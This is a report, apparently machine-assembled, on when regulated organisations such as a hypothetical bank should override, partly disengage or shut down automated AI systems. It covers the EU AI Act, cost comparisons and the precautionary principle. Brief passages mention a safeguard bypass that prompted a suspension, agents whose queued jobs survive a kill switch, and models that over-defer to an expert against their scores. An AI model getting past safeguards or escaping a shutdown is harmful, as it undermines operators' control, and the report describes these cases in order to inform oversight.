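# When an AI system in a regulated sector must be taken out of automated operation

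## What it means to disengage an automated system

Disengaging an AI system means ending automated operation for some or all of its decisions. A system is in automated operation when its outputs take effect without a person approving each one. Regulated banks, exchanges, hospitals, public agencies, vehicle operators and utilities run AI this way, and they need to know when to hand decisions back to people, switch to a simpler system, or stop making those decisions altogether.

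A hypothetical bank has bought an AI model that screens card payments for fraud. The model scores each payment in a fraction of a second and declines any that look suspicious, without staff seeing them first. This works for two years, but in the first week of the summer holidays the model begins to decline payments from honest customers, such as a family at a petrol station abroad and a pensioner collecting a prescription.

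In an *override*, a person replaces or reverses one output while the system keeps running. For example, a bank analyst may take a customer's call and release a payment that the model had held. In a *partial disengagement*, the system stops acting on some cases but continues with others. If complaints accumulate, the bank might stop the model from acting on foreign payments but keep using it for domestic ones. In a *full disengagement*, the model makes no live decisions. The *fallback* is the arrangement that replaces the AI while it is off. It may be staff, fixed rules, an older model, or a suspension of service, in which case customers cannot use their cards until the bank fixes the fault. *Restart* is the return to automated operation.

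The event or measurement that starts a disengagement is the *trigger*. The *threshold* is the value at which a measurement becomes a trigger. For example, a bank might measure the share of declined payments that customers later confirm as their own, and disengage its system when that share reaches the threshold. A *kill switch* is a control that stops a system immediately. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity when it crosses a set limit.

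Some terms describe a system before anything goes wrong. A *risk tier* is a class that a regulator or an organisation assigns to a use of AI in advance, according to the harm it could do. *Materiality* is how much depends on the system, in transactions, people affected or money at stake. The *provider* supplies the system and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction. A bank that builds a model for its own use under its own name is both provider and deployer.

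ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses "disengagement" in the opposite sense from this report. In the standard, "disengagement of control" means that the controller, a human or another external agent, gives up control of the system. When the bank's analysts take over from the model, the standard's term is "engagement".

### From override to withdrawal

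Seven steps lead from correcting one payment to taking the product off the market.

| Step | What still runs | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Override of one output | The model, on every payment | The model, except for the one payment an analyst corrects |
| Human approval of every output | The model, as an adviser | Analysts, with the model's score in front of them |
| Lower limits on amount or scope | The model, on small payments only | The model below the limit; analysts or fixed rules above it |
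| Removal of one function or customer group | The model, for everyone except (say) customers abroad | The fallback for travellers, the model for the rest |
| Replacement by a fallback | Card payments; the model may go on scoring in the background, without effect | Fixed rules, an older model or staff |
| Full shutdown | Nothing of the model; card payments only if a fallback is ready | The fallback, or no one |
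| Withdrawal from the market | Copies already in use, until someone recalls them | The model at banks that have it; other means at banks that can no longer buy it |

The order reflects how much of the model's role survives, not how much disruption each option causes. Requiring human approval of every output keeps the model running, but if the analysts really decide, it is already full disengagement. It ends automated operation for every payment at once, and a shopper at a till cannot wait ten minutes for an analyst. Often, though, it is doubtful that the analysts really decide. If an analyst approves every suggestion without scrutiny, the model is still in automated operation. The Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to notice *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

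The middle rows leave the most room for judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a radiologist overrides a wrong output in one patient's report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected indications and reports the problem to the vendor. The tool stays in use for everyone else. For AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similarly graded measures, from throttling and pausing to isolation and then full termination. The trade publication TechTarget describes a "soft pause" that suspends one troubled transaction queue and leaves the agent otherwise intact.

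Withdrawal is the most severe step for the provider, but it may do nothing for a pensioner whose bank already has the system. Under the European Commission's text of the definitions, withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it where deployers already have it. A regulator who wants to stop the bank's copy has to use recall.

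### Capability, criterion and authority

Whether anyone can stop an automated system, when they must stop it, and who decides are separate questions. People perhaps confuse them because a stop button seems to settle all three.

Suppose a law requires only that every automated payment system have a control with which its operator can halt it. A bank could install the control, test it every month, and still comply while its model declines honest customers for a week, because the law sets no criterion for when the system must be halted.

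The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. It does not specify a measurement or event that would require them to do so. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this requirement and others like it rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam.

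The AI Act does supply a criterion elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It sets no numerical threshold, so the bank would still have to decide what gives it "reason". Article 26 also separates the duty to report from the duty to stop. Its sentence on serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to property, requires the deployer to inform the provider and the authorities immediately but not to suspend use, which depends on the separate test of risk.

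Neither article would apply to the bank's fraud model. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness but excepts those for detecting financial fraud. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the exception depends on the system's main intended purpose. The bank's credit-scoring model would be on the list, and the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* apply to such systems from 2 December 2027.

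Standards and guidance handle the three questions in different ways. ISO/IEC covers only capability. It defines a system as controllable if it can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions, and it explicitly makes no assumption about who the controller is. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US standards agency, includes risks that "exceed tolerance thresholds" among the reasons to bypass or deactivate a system, and each organisation sets its own tolerance. The Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* calls for organisations to define both the criteria and the responsible parties, but specifies neither. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has developers build the mechanism and deployers set the thresholds. That seems right for the bank, which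 knows how a declined prescription payment affects its customers, although it may know too little about the model to choose a good measurement.

Legal scholars have drawn similar distinctions. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asks what people must oversee, when, and who must do it. Perez adds the question of whose knowledge counts, and offers some evidence that the distinctions matter in practice. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Judgements about what somebody could have done are uncertain,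 whoever does the coding, but these suggest that a bank whose model wrongs its customers is more likely to lack a person with the power to stop it than the technical means to do so.

An operator that cannot disengage a system for only some users may have to disengage it for everyone. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order required only a partial disengagement, but Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass.

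### Standing rules and triggers

Some uses of AI require a human whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, deployers of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The rule applies to every match from the first day and does not depend on any measurement. Strictly speaking, this is not disengagement, because automated operation never began.

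Under the duty to suspend in Article 26, by contrast, the system runs until something that arises during operation requires it to be stopped or restricted. For the bank, "an analyst reviews every declined payment over €5,000" is a standing rule, while "analysts take over all declines once too many turn out to be genuine" is a trigger. Reviewers under a standing rule may grow careless because most of what they see is fine, whereas a trigger can fail because nobody takes the measurement or nobody acts on it.

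Gaube and colleagues allow for both interventions that an organisation fixes in advance and those that professionals decide on the spot. Both count as operation under a trigger. For example, an experienced analyst who notices that every blocked customer is on holiday has good reason to disengage the model, even if no dashboard shows this pattern.

### The model and the service

Switching off a bank's fraud model need not stop card payments, because the bank's authorisation system, which approves or declines each payment, can carry on with fixed rules. If that system cannot work without the model's score and goes down too, the card network has its own fallback. When an issuing bank cannot respond in real time, Visa "stands in" and approves or declines the payment by pre-defined rules. According to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, every issuer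 on Visa's network has this backup, which acts in milliseconds using parameters the issuers create.

A fallback makes errors too. Visa (2023) warned that static, rule-based backups can cause many unnecessary declines, which is what the bank's customers were complaining about. Visa was promoting a replacement at the time, an AI model that imitates the issuer's usual decisions and, by Visa's own figures, approves up to 50% more transactions than the older stand-in system. That figure is a maximum reported by the seller, so it deserves some caution. But a bank that stops its AI for declining honest customers may end up using rules that decline more of them, or another company's AI.

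Stopping the model may also not be enough. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that an agent may already have launched jobs, updated records or passed instructions to other services. Cutting off the model prevents its next response but does not stop those actions. Queued tasks may continue, and backup environments in another region may start up. Shutting down the whole data centre could also disrupt unrelated trading and settlement systems in the same building. Some services cannot pause at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives driving as an example of a task that another system must take over after a shutdown.

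This is why choosing a "safe state" takes some thought. If the bank's system halts by declining everything, the bank's money is safe but the pensioner goes without medicine. If it halts by approving everything, fraud goes through. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences or loss of control, and gives the example of an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan, which has failed but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. On that reading, the fraud model could decline honest customers all week and remain in a safe state, so the bank needs another criterion for stopping it.

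### Two hard cases

A bank may leave its fraud model running and tell its analysts to ignore the outputs. Whether this counts as disengagement depends on where the outputs go. If the payment system still declines a card before any analyst sees the case, automated operation continues despite the instruction. If the score appears only on a screen and the analysts decide on other grounds, the model makes no live decisions and is fully disengaged, even though it is still running. A practical test is whether deleting the scores would change what happens to any customer. It could if, for instance, a second system that the bank has forgotten about reads the scores to set spending limits, or if an analyst who can see "94% likely fraud" finds it hard to disregard. Hiding the score from analysts while storing it for engineers removes its influence on the analysts and keeps a record that will be useful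 when the bank considers a restart.

*A system that refuses 30% of its cases by design.* Many systems act only when they are confident enough. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a calibrated decision model, sets out the usual policy: the system decides a case if its confidence $\hat p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise defers it. Two quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of all $N$ cases that the system decides, and *selective risk* is the share of errors among those it decides:

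$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{\hat p_j\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{\hat p_j\ge\tau,\ \text{answer wrong}\}}{\#\{\hat p_j\ge\tau\}}$$

Suppose the system receives 10,000 payments, decides 7,000 and gets 140 of those wrong. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%. The analysts' mistakes on the other 3,000 appear in neither figure.

The 3,000 deferrals follow a standing rule and never entered automated operation, so they are not a disengagement. If the bank raises $\tau$ after a bad week, so that the system decides only 5,000 cases, it has carried out a partial disengagement. Deferrals can also rise while $\tau$ stays the same, for example from 3,000 to 4,500 because unusual holiday payments lower the model's confidence. This too is a partial disengagement, by the system itself, because 1,500 cases of a kind it used to decide automatically now go to analysts. Their workload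 rises by half without anyone having decided to increase it.

*GLiDE* distinguishes two kinds of refusal: deferral, which the model's user imposes after training and can set at any threshold, and abstention, where the model has learned in training to answer "I don't know". The bank can change a deferral threshold in an afternoon, but changing what the model abstains from would probably require the provider to retrain it, so abstention is of little use as an emergency control.

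*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for use in companies, treats human review as part of the operating policy being evaluated. If a bank approved its system on the understanding that people would handle 30% of cases, those people are part of what it approved. If they leave or fall a week behind, the arrangement that passed the evaluation no longer exists, even though the model has not changed.

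## When stopping does less harm than continuing

A bank that switches off a faulty fraud model still has to screen its payments, and whatever takes over the screening makes mistakes too. How bad the model has become is therefore only half of the question. The bank should disengage it when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of the fallback plus the cost of switching:

$$D\sum_k N_k\,e_k^{\text{AI}}\,h_k \;>\; D\sum_k N_k\,e_k^{\text{fallback}}\,h_k \;+\; K$$

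The sums run over the kinds of error, *k*, since a fraud model can both block an honest customer and let a thief through. Volume, *N*, is the number of decisions a day (for missed fraud it is easier to count dollars). The error rate, *e*, is the share that go wrong. For the AI, this must be the current rate, with the fault, not the rate in last year's validation report. Expected duration, *D*, is how many more days the fault will probably last. Losses from before today don't count, because neither choice recovers them. *K* is the cost of moving to the fallback and back, including tests, payments that fail during the change, and the pay of any extra staff.

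The harm per error, *h*, depends partly on whether errors can be reversed. Suppose each wrong block costs the bank $10 in phone calls and lost fees, and staff reverse 95% of wrong blocks before the customer gives up. Each of the other 5% loses the bank a customer worth $100. The average harm is then $10 + 0.05 × $100 = $15. If staff couldn't reverse any of them, the average would be $110, and the same error rate would do more than seven times the harm.

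In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) similarly assign dollar costs to a language model's mistakes, delays and refusals to answer. On hard mathematics questions, slower "reasoning" models made better economic sense once a mistake cost more than one cent. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that errors probably cost far more than running the model wherever the work matters. This suggests that a bank choosing a fallback should consider the cost of errors before the cost of staff. Delay still needs a separate estimate, because a shopper is waiting at the till.

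### The bank's fault in dollars

The bank screens 2 million payments a day, and thieves attempt $1 million of fraud. A working model wrongly blocks 0.1% of payments and misses 10% of the fraud. The fault raises wrong blocks to 0.6% and leaves the missed fraud unchanged. Assume that monitoring has already picked up the rise. Continuing then costs, per day,

$$2{,}000{,}000\times 0.006\times \$15+\$100{,}000=\$180{,}000+\$100{,}000=\$280{,}000.$$

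The fallback is a set of fixed rules that wrongly block 0.3% of payments and miss 40% of the fraud. Full disengagement costs

$$2{,}000{,}000\times 0.003\times \$15+\$400{,}000=\$90{,}000+\$400{,}000=\$490{,}000.$$

So the broken model is still better than the rules, by $210,000 a day. A bank that halted it because "six times the normal rate" sounds alarming would halve its wrong blocks and quadruple its missed fraud. A full stop beats continuing only when the wrong-block rate, *r*, satisfies

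$$2{,}000{,}000\times r\times \$15+\$100{,}000>\$490{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r>\frac{390{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000}=1.3\%.$$

Now suppose the fault lies entirely in payments made abroad, which are one tenth of the payments and carry one tenth of the fraud. The other 1.8 million payments still have a wrong-block rate of 0.1%, which accounts for 1,800 of the day's 12,000 wrong blocks. The remaining 10,200 fall on 200,000 foreign payments, a rate of 5.1%. The bank can move only those to the rules:

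$$\underbrace{1{,}800\times\$15+\$90{,}000}_{\text{model, domestic payments}}+\underbrace{600\times\$15+\$40{,}000}_{\text{rules, foreign payments}}=\$117{,}000+\$49{,}000=\$166{,}000.$$

| Per day | Wrong blocks | Their cost | Fraud missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the fault | 2,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Faulty model continues | 12,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 | $280,000 |
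| Full disengagement | 6,000 | $90,000 | $400,000 | $490,000 |
| Partial disengagement | 2,400 | $36,000 | $130,000 | $166,000 |

Partial disengagement does better than full disengagement on both kinds of error, so it remains the better choice whatever a wrong block costs. The 1.3% threshold for a full stop matters only to a bank that cannot separate the foreign payments or does not trust its diagnosis that the fault is confined to them. The same threshold applies to the foreign payments alone, because they carry a proportional share of the fraud, and their rate of 5.1% is far above it. A bank that watched only the overall rate of 0.6% would have seen no reason to act.

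These totals leave out *K*. If moving the foreign payments to the rules and back costs $300,000, the bank needs 2.6 days to recover that at a saving of $114,000 a day. It should therefore leave the model running if engineers will fix the fault in two days. If the fault lasts a week, switching saves $498,000 after costs. If a full stop also costs $300,000, the break-even rate rises from 1.3% to 2.3% for a one-day fault and to 1.5% for a five-day fault.

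A bank that expects every morning that the fix will arrive by evening will never switch, because one day's saving doesn't cover the $300,000 cost of switching. After a week, it will have lost the $498,000 it would have saved by switching on the first day. Preparation helps more than better forecasts here. If the bank has already tested its rules on foreign payments and the change costs only $20,000, switching saves money whenever a fault lasts longer than about four hours.

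### Handing over a single payment

The same comparison works for one payment at a time. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an item. The refusal is the *reject option*, an older name for deferral. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of later work, give it three costs: a correct prediction, a rejection and an error, written C_c, C_r and C_e. If the prediction is wrong with probability *p*, handing over is cheaper when

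$$p\,C_e+(1-p)\,C_c>C_r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_r-C_c}{C_e-C_c}.$$

A correct prediction normally carries no loss, so the system hands a case over for review when the probability of error exceeds the loss from review divided by the loss from an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a ratio of 0.2, at which the system decides only if it is more than 80% sure. It would decide whether it was 88% or 96% sure. In a choice between two answers, a ratio above one half rules out review, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

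Suppose an analyst's check costs the bank $6, including the customer's wait, and is always right. Wrongly declining a payment costs $15, so an analyst should check a payment the model is about to decline if the chance that the customer is honest exceeds 6/15, or 40%. Wrongly approving a $600 payment costs $600, so an analyst should check one the model is about to approve if the chance of fraud exceeds 1%. An analyst should therefore check a $600 payment whenever the chance of fraud is between 1% and 60%. A $5 payment is never worth checking, and the model should approve it unless the chance of fraud exceeds 75%.

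Consulting real analysts is harder to justify because they make mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general condition that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that reviewing an output that is very likely wrong can still be a poor use of a reviewer's time, if the reviewer can do nothing about it or little depends on it. On that paper's benchmark, ranking outputs by review value and ranking them by risk alone performed about the same on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Review value did better on another, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

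Chow's rule also treats each payment as if an analyst were free to take it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that assigns a whole batch of fraud cases at once, within each reviewer's capacity. On a busy day, some payments that would warrant a check if considered alone won't get one.

Chow's rule requires someone to set the costs of review and error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, basing the cost of review on reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error on the revenue lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so Chow's rule would send a post to a person only if the model was more than 64% likely to be wrong. The paper's cost formula adds a cost for each missed error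 and also subtracts one for each caught error, which counts the same benefit twice and lowers the threshold to 32%. The threshold the researchers found by trial was near 50%. Both costs are the company's own, so the calculation assigns no cost to mistakenly removing the post of someone who stays a customer.

Chow's rule needs the true probability of error, but a bank has only the model's estimate. Hendrickx and colleagues regard the rule as inappropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data and inexact. They prefer to set the threshold from the classifier's measured rates of true and false alarms. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proves the same weakness and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A fault in the model makes the problem much worse. In the first week of the holidays, the fraud model may assign a 95% probability of fraud to a family's genuine payment at a foreign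 petrol station, and a confidence threshold is unlikely to send that payment to an analyst. The case-by-case rule works only while the model is sound, so the bank still needs the system-wide comparison.

The bank also should not leave the handover decision to a language model. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven models with published weights could either answer a question themselves or consult an expert and have points deducted. A right answer earned one point. The best policy was to consult when the model's confidence fell below the expert's stated accuracy minus the points deducted. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while answering alone earned 0 or 1. The models still asked for help on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. These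 seven models are fairly small, but in a wider test of 46 models, 16 asked for help more than half the time at the same deduction.

In another experiment, You and colleagues held the candidate answers fixed and let an external rule choose between model and expert. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's overall accuracy did about as well as one that used the model's confidence on each question. This is encouraging for the bank, because it may know the model's error rate on foreign payments long before it has reliable confidence scores.

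### A formula for automation risk

Chow's rule chooses who decides one case. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, ask how much automation an organisation should allow in the first place. They split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

$$\text{expected loss}=f\cdot q(A)\cdot s$$

Here *f* is the probability that the system fails, and *s* is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs. The middle factor, *q*(*A*), is the probability that a failure causes harm when the level of automation is *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a failure causes harm exactly when someone or something acts on the failed output, *q*(*A*) is the probability of that action. An organisation can measure this by timing its kill switch, counting how many bad outputs staff override, and recording how long errors go unnoticed. Srivastava and Sah score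 *A* by the worst of three dimensions: who holds the decision, how hard an override is, and how slowly staff detect failures. A bank therefore counts as highly automated if its analysts are excellent but hear of problems a week late.

Their worked example is a lender with 1,000 applications a month, a failure rate of 3% and an average harm of $50,000. With 85% of failures going through, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275,000 a month. With human review it is 15% and $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the lender gains $950,000. To find the best level of automation, they minimise the total cost

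$$TC(A)=C_{\text{auto}}(A)+C_{\text{oversight}}(A)+f\,q(A)\,s,$$

which balances cheaper operation against failures that get through. The "Bayesian" part is that an organisation can start from the base rate of harm in its sector and revise it as incidents accumulate.

The formula is useful because it separates a model's accuracy from the checks around it, which are often cheaper to improve. But it has a large gap as a criterion for disengagement, because it assumes that only the AI's failures cause harm and so has no term for the errors of whatever replaces the AI. At the bank, fixed rules would let through an extra $300,000 of fraud each day, which the bank could include only as a cost of oversight. In the lender's calculation, reviewers catch 85% of the system's failures and never turn down a good applicant themselves. Leaving out the replacement's errors tends to make more human control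 look safer than it is.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may be false, since a firm that trusts its automation may test it less. They leave open whether each failure does more harm when a system is more automated, which seems likely for an agent that takes twenty steps before anyone checks them.

The paper's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and by 0.9, and conclude that the release had a 98% chance of failing. This wrongly treats 0.9, their score for the level of automation, as the probability of harm, and a single realised loss as an expected loss. The paper also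 emphasises oversight, yet in its two counterfactuals better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, while better oversight cuts it only to $74 million.

Srivastava and Sah leave the empirical test to future work. A companion paper, *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, reports an exploratory test on 203 financial incidents from a public database. Harm was 5.76 times as likely in highly automated systems as in supervised ones, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 8.37. The direction is plausible, but the size is very uncertain. The companion paper sorted its incidents by keyword, while Srivastava and Sah call for expert coding and more than 500 cases. Incident databases also miss many failures that a supervisor caught quietly, and nobody knows how many.

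### Harms and rights outside the sum

Pricing a wrong block at $15 is reasonable for an embarrassed shopper but absurd for a pensioner who goes without heart medicine. One response is to ask what price would change the decision. A full stop prevents 6,000 wrong blocks a day and lets through $300,000 more fraud, so it is better than continuing only if preventing a wrong block is worth more than $50. Moving only the foreign payments prevents 9,600 wrong blocks for $30,000 of extra fraud, or about $3 each. People who disagree widely about the value of a missed prescription can still agree that preventing a wrong block is worth $3. The method fails when the break-even price falls within the range they disagree about, and somebody then has to judge what a wrong block is worth.

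In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission advises public bodies to compare action with inaction on more than economic grounds, and to put the protection of health ahead of economic considerations. For the bank, this would mean leaving pharmacy payments out of the comparison and handling them first.

Rights raise a different difficulty, because the total harm can be low while one group bears nearly all of it. Suppose the tenth of payments with the 5.1% error rate came from customers of one nationality, and the bank could not separate them from the rest. Continuing would still cost $210,000 a day less than using the rules. But most people would deny that money saved on fraud elsewhere can justify wrongly treating those customers as thieves fifty times as often as everyone else, and doing so may well be unlawful discrimination.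 The usual solution is to treat the right as a limit instead of a cost. The bank first excludes every option in which any group's wrong-block rate exceeds, say, 1%, and then picks the cheapest option left. That excludes continuing, so the bank switches the model off and accepts the extra cost of $210,000 a day.

The repair has its own weakness, because the extra $300,000 of stolen money also belongs to someone. If fraud victims have a claim to protection too, a second limit may rule out the fallback, and the organisation then has to rank the claims or suspend the service. Considering rights therefore narrows the comparison a good deal but doesn't replace it.

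### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

The calculation can include irreversible harm. Suppose the bank's model is working normally and costs $130,000 a day, against $490,000 for the rules. An odd pattern suggests a 5% chance that criminals have found a way through, which would cost an unrecoverable $10 million today and which the rules would block. Continuing has an expected cost of $130,000 + 0.05 × $10 million = $630,000, so the bank should switch to the rules for the day, even though there is a 95% chance that nothing is wrong. If the alarm proves false, it can return to the model tomorrow.

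Average losses are a poor guide, however, when one bad day would end the firm or kill people. A failed bank cannot recover its losses on later good days. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) compares a process with no AI, partial AI and full AI by average total losses and by the probability that total losses exceed a chosen limit. An organisation can then reject any option whose chance of ruin is too high, even if its losses on an ordinary day are low.

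If the bank has never seen such an attack, it has no record of its own to support the 5% estimate. *Statistical Scenario Modelling* proposes borrowing the distribution of losses from a comparable process until the AI has its own record, which is sensible if the processes really are comparable. The bank can also calculate a break-even point, as with the price of a wrong block. Stopping costs an extra $360,000 and the possible loss is $10 million, so a stop pays if the probability exceeds 3.6%. The bank's experts may be unable to choose between 5% and 20%, but stopping pays at either figure.

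A more cautious method relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, explains a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a guardrail that blocks an action if that theory puts the probability of harm above a threshold. If the bank's engineers have three plausible theories, which put the chance of an attack at 0, 1% and 8%, the guardrail uses 8% and the bank stops. With enough data, this cautious estimate eventually becomes an upper bound on the true probability, provided the true theory is among those considered. The result depends on who decides which theories are plausible, since the guardrail will block every action if the list is long enough, but a short list may omit the true theory.

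### The argument over precaution

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known response to risks whose probabilities are unknown. Under its weak version, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with the Wingspread statement of 1998, which puts more weight on a duty to act. In the strong version that the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes, the threat need not even be serious or irreversible, and anyone whose activity creates a risk must prove that the activity is safe.

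The weak version hardly conflicts with the cost comparison. Under the weak version, the bank should not wait for proof that the model is at fault before it moves foreign payments to the rules, and the cost comparison already allowed it to act without that proof. The strong version would set a much simpler criterion: the bank must switch off the model unless it can show that the model is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this criterion forbids everything, because every option, including doing nothing, creates risks. The bank cannot prove that its fixed rules are safe either, since they miss $400,000 of fraud a day. A strong precautionary rule seems to settle the question only when people examine the AI's risks and ignore the fallback's, so it works best where the fallback is harmless, such as a short delay to a decision that isn't urgent.

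Japan's nuclear shutdown shows the harm that can follow when a decision to stop a system ignores what will replace it. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, all the country's nuclear stations stopped, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. According to the Cato Institute's brief on the study, the accident's toll was 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from higher prices would likely exceed that total within four years if the estimates held for the whole country. The abstract of the later journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), repeats the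 finding about cold weather but not the claim that higher prices caused more deaths than the accident.

Even if that claim is right, it compares the wrong things. The accident's victims would have died whether or not the other stations stopped. The decision should have depended on whether the chance of a second accident, multiplied by the deaths it would cause, outweighed the deaths from higher electricity prices. The study measured only the deaths from higher prices. It does establish that the fallback killed people, and anyone who orders a stop for safety should have to check beforehand whether the fallback would cause deaths.

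The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle avoids most of Sunstein's objection. It applies only when there are signs of a dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation leaves the risk uncertain. Measures must be proportionate and open to review as evidence arrives. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it is not always proportionate. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, lists stopping distribution and withdrawing a product among the possible measures, and states that authorities may, case by case, require the producer to prove the absence of danger. For the bank, this means partly disengaging the model at the first credible sign of a fault, for as long as the uncertainty lasts, while the model's provider is responsible for finding out what went wrong.

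Someone must still decide how credible a sign has to be. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding whether to take precautions in case AI systems can suffer. The precautionary principle applies above some "significant" probability, but the deep uncertainty that calls for precaution also makes it hard to tell whether a case has reached that threshold. It also matters whether a supervisor must act once the threshold is reached. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on international law and AI, discusses whether precaution obliges a state to act against irreversible damage or only permits it to, and argues that states have an obligation to regulate AI. If a supervisor were only permitted to act, it could let a faulty model run for weeks without breaking any rule.

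## Risk levels that require a human from the start

A cost comparison needs error rates, which aren't available for a system before it is in use. Legislators know even less about any particular system because they write rules for every bank and hospital at once. They therefore sort uses of AI into risk tiers and attach standing rules to each tier. Some rules require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person be able to step in.

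### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans practices in its highest risk tier, however closely people supervise them. Most of the Act's duties apply to the next tier, high-risk systems. Only transparency duties apply to systems in the tier below that.

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product, as with medical devices. The second is when the system's purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

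The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how to apply both routes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists 23 July as the consultation's end date. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official reading of Article 6.

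The classification of the bank's credit-scoring model depends first on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The list of high-risk uses includes models that estimate whether a person will repay a mortgage, but not models that assess only companies. The European Commission's draft also excludes models used solely for travel loans or premium credit cards, because it does not count these as essential services.

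The European Commission would treat a general assistant as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. One line in the terms of service excluding a use is not enough when the advertising promotes that use. If a bank turns a general assistant that was not high-risk into a credit scorer, the bank itself may take on the provider's duties.

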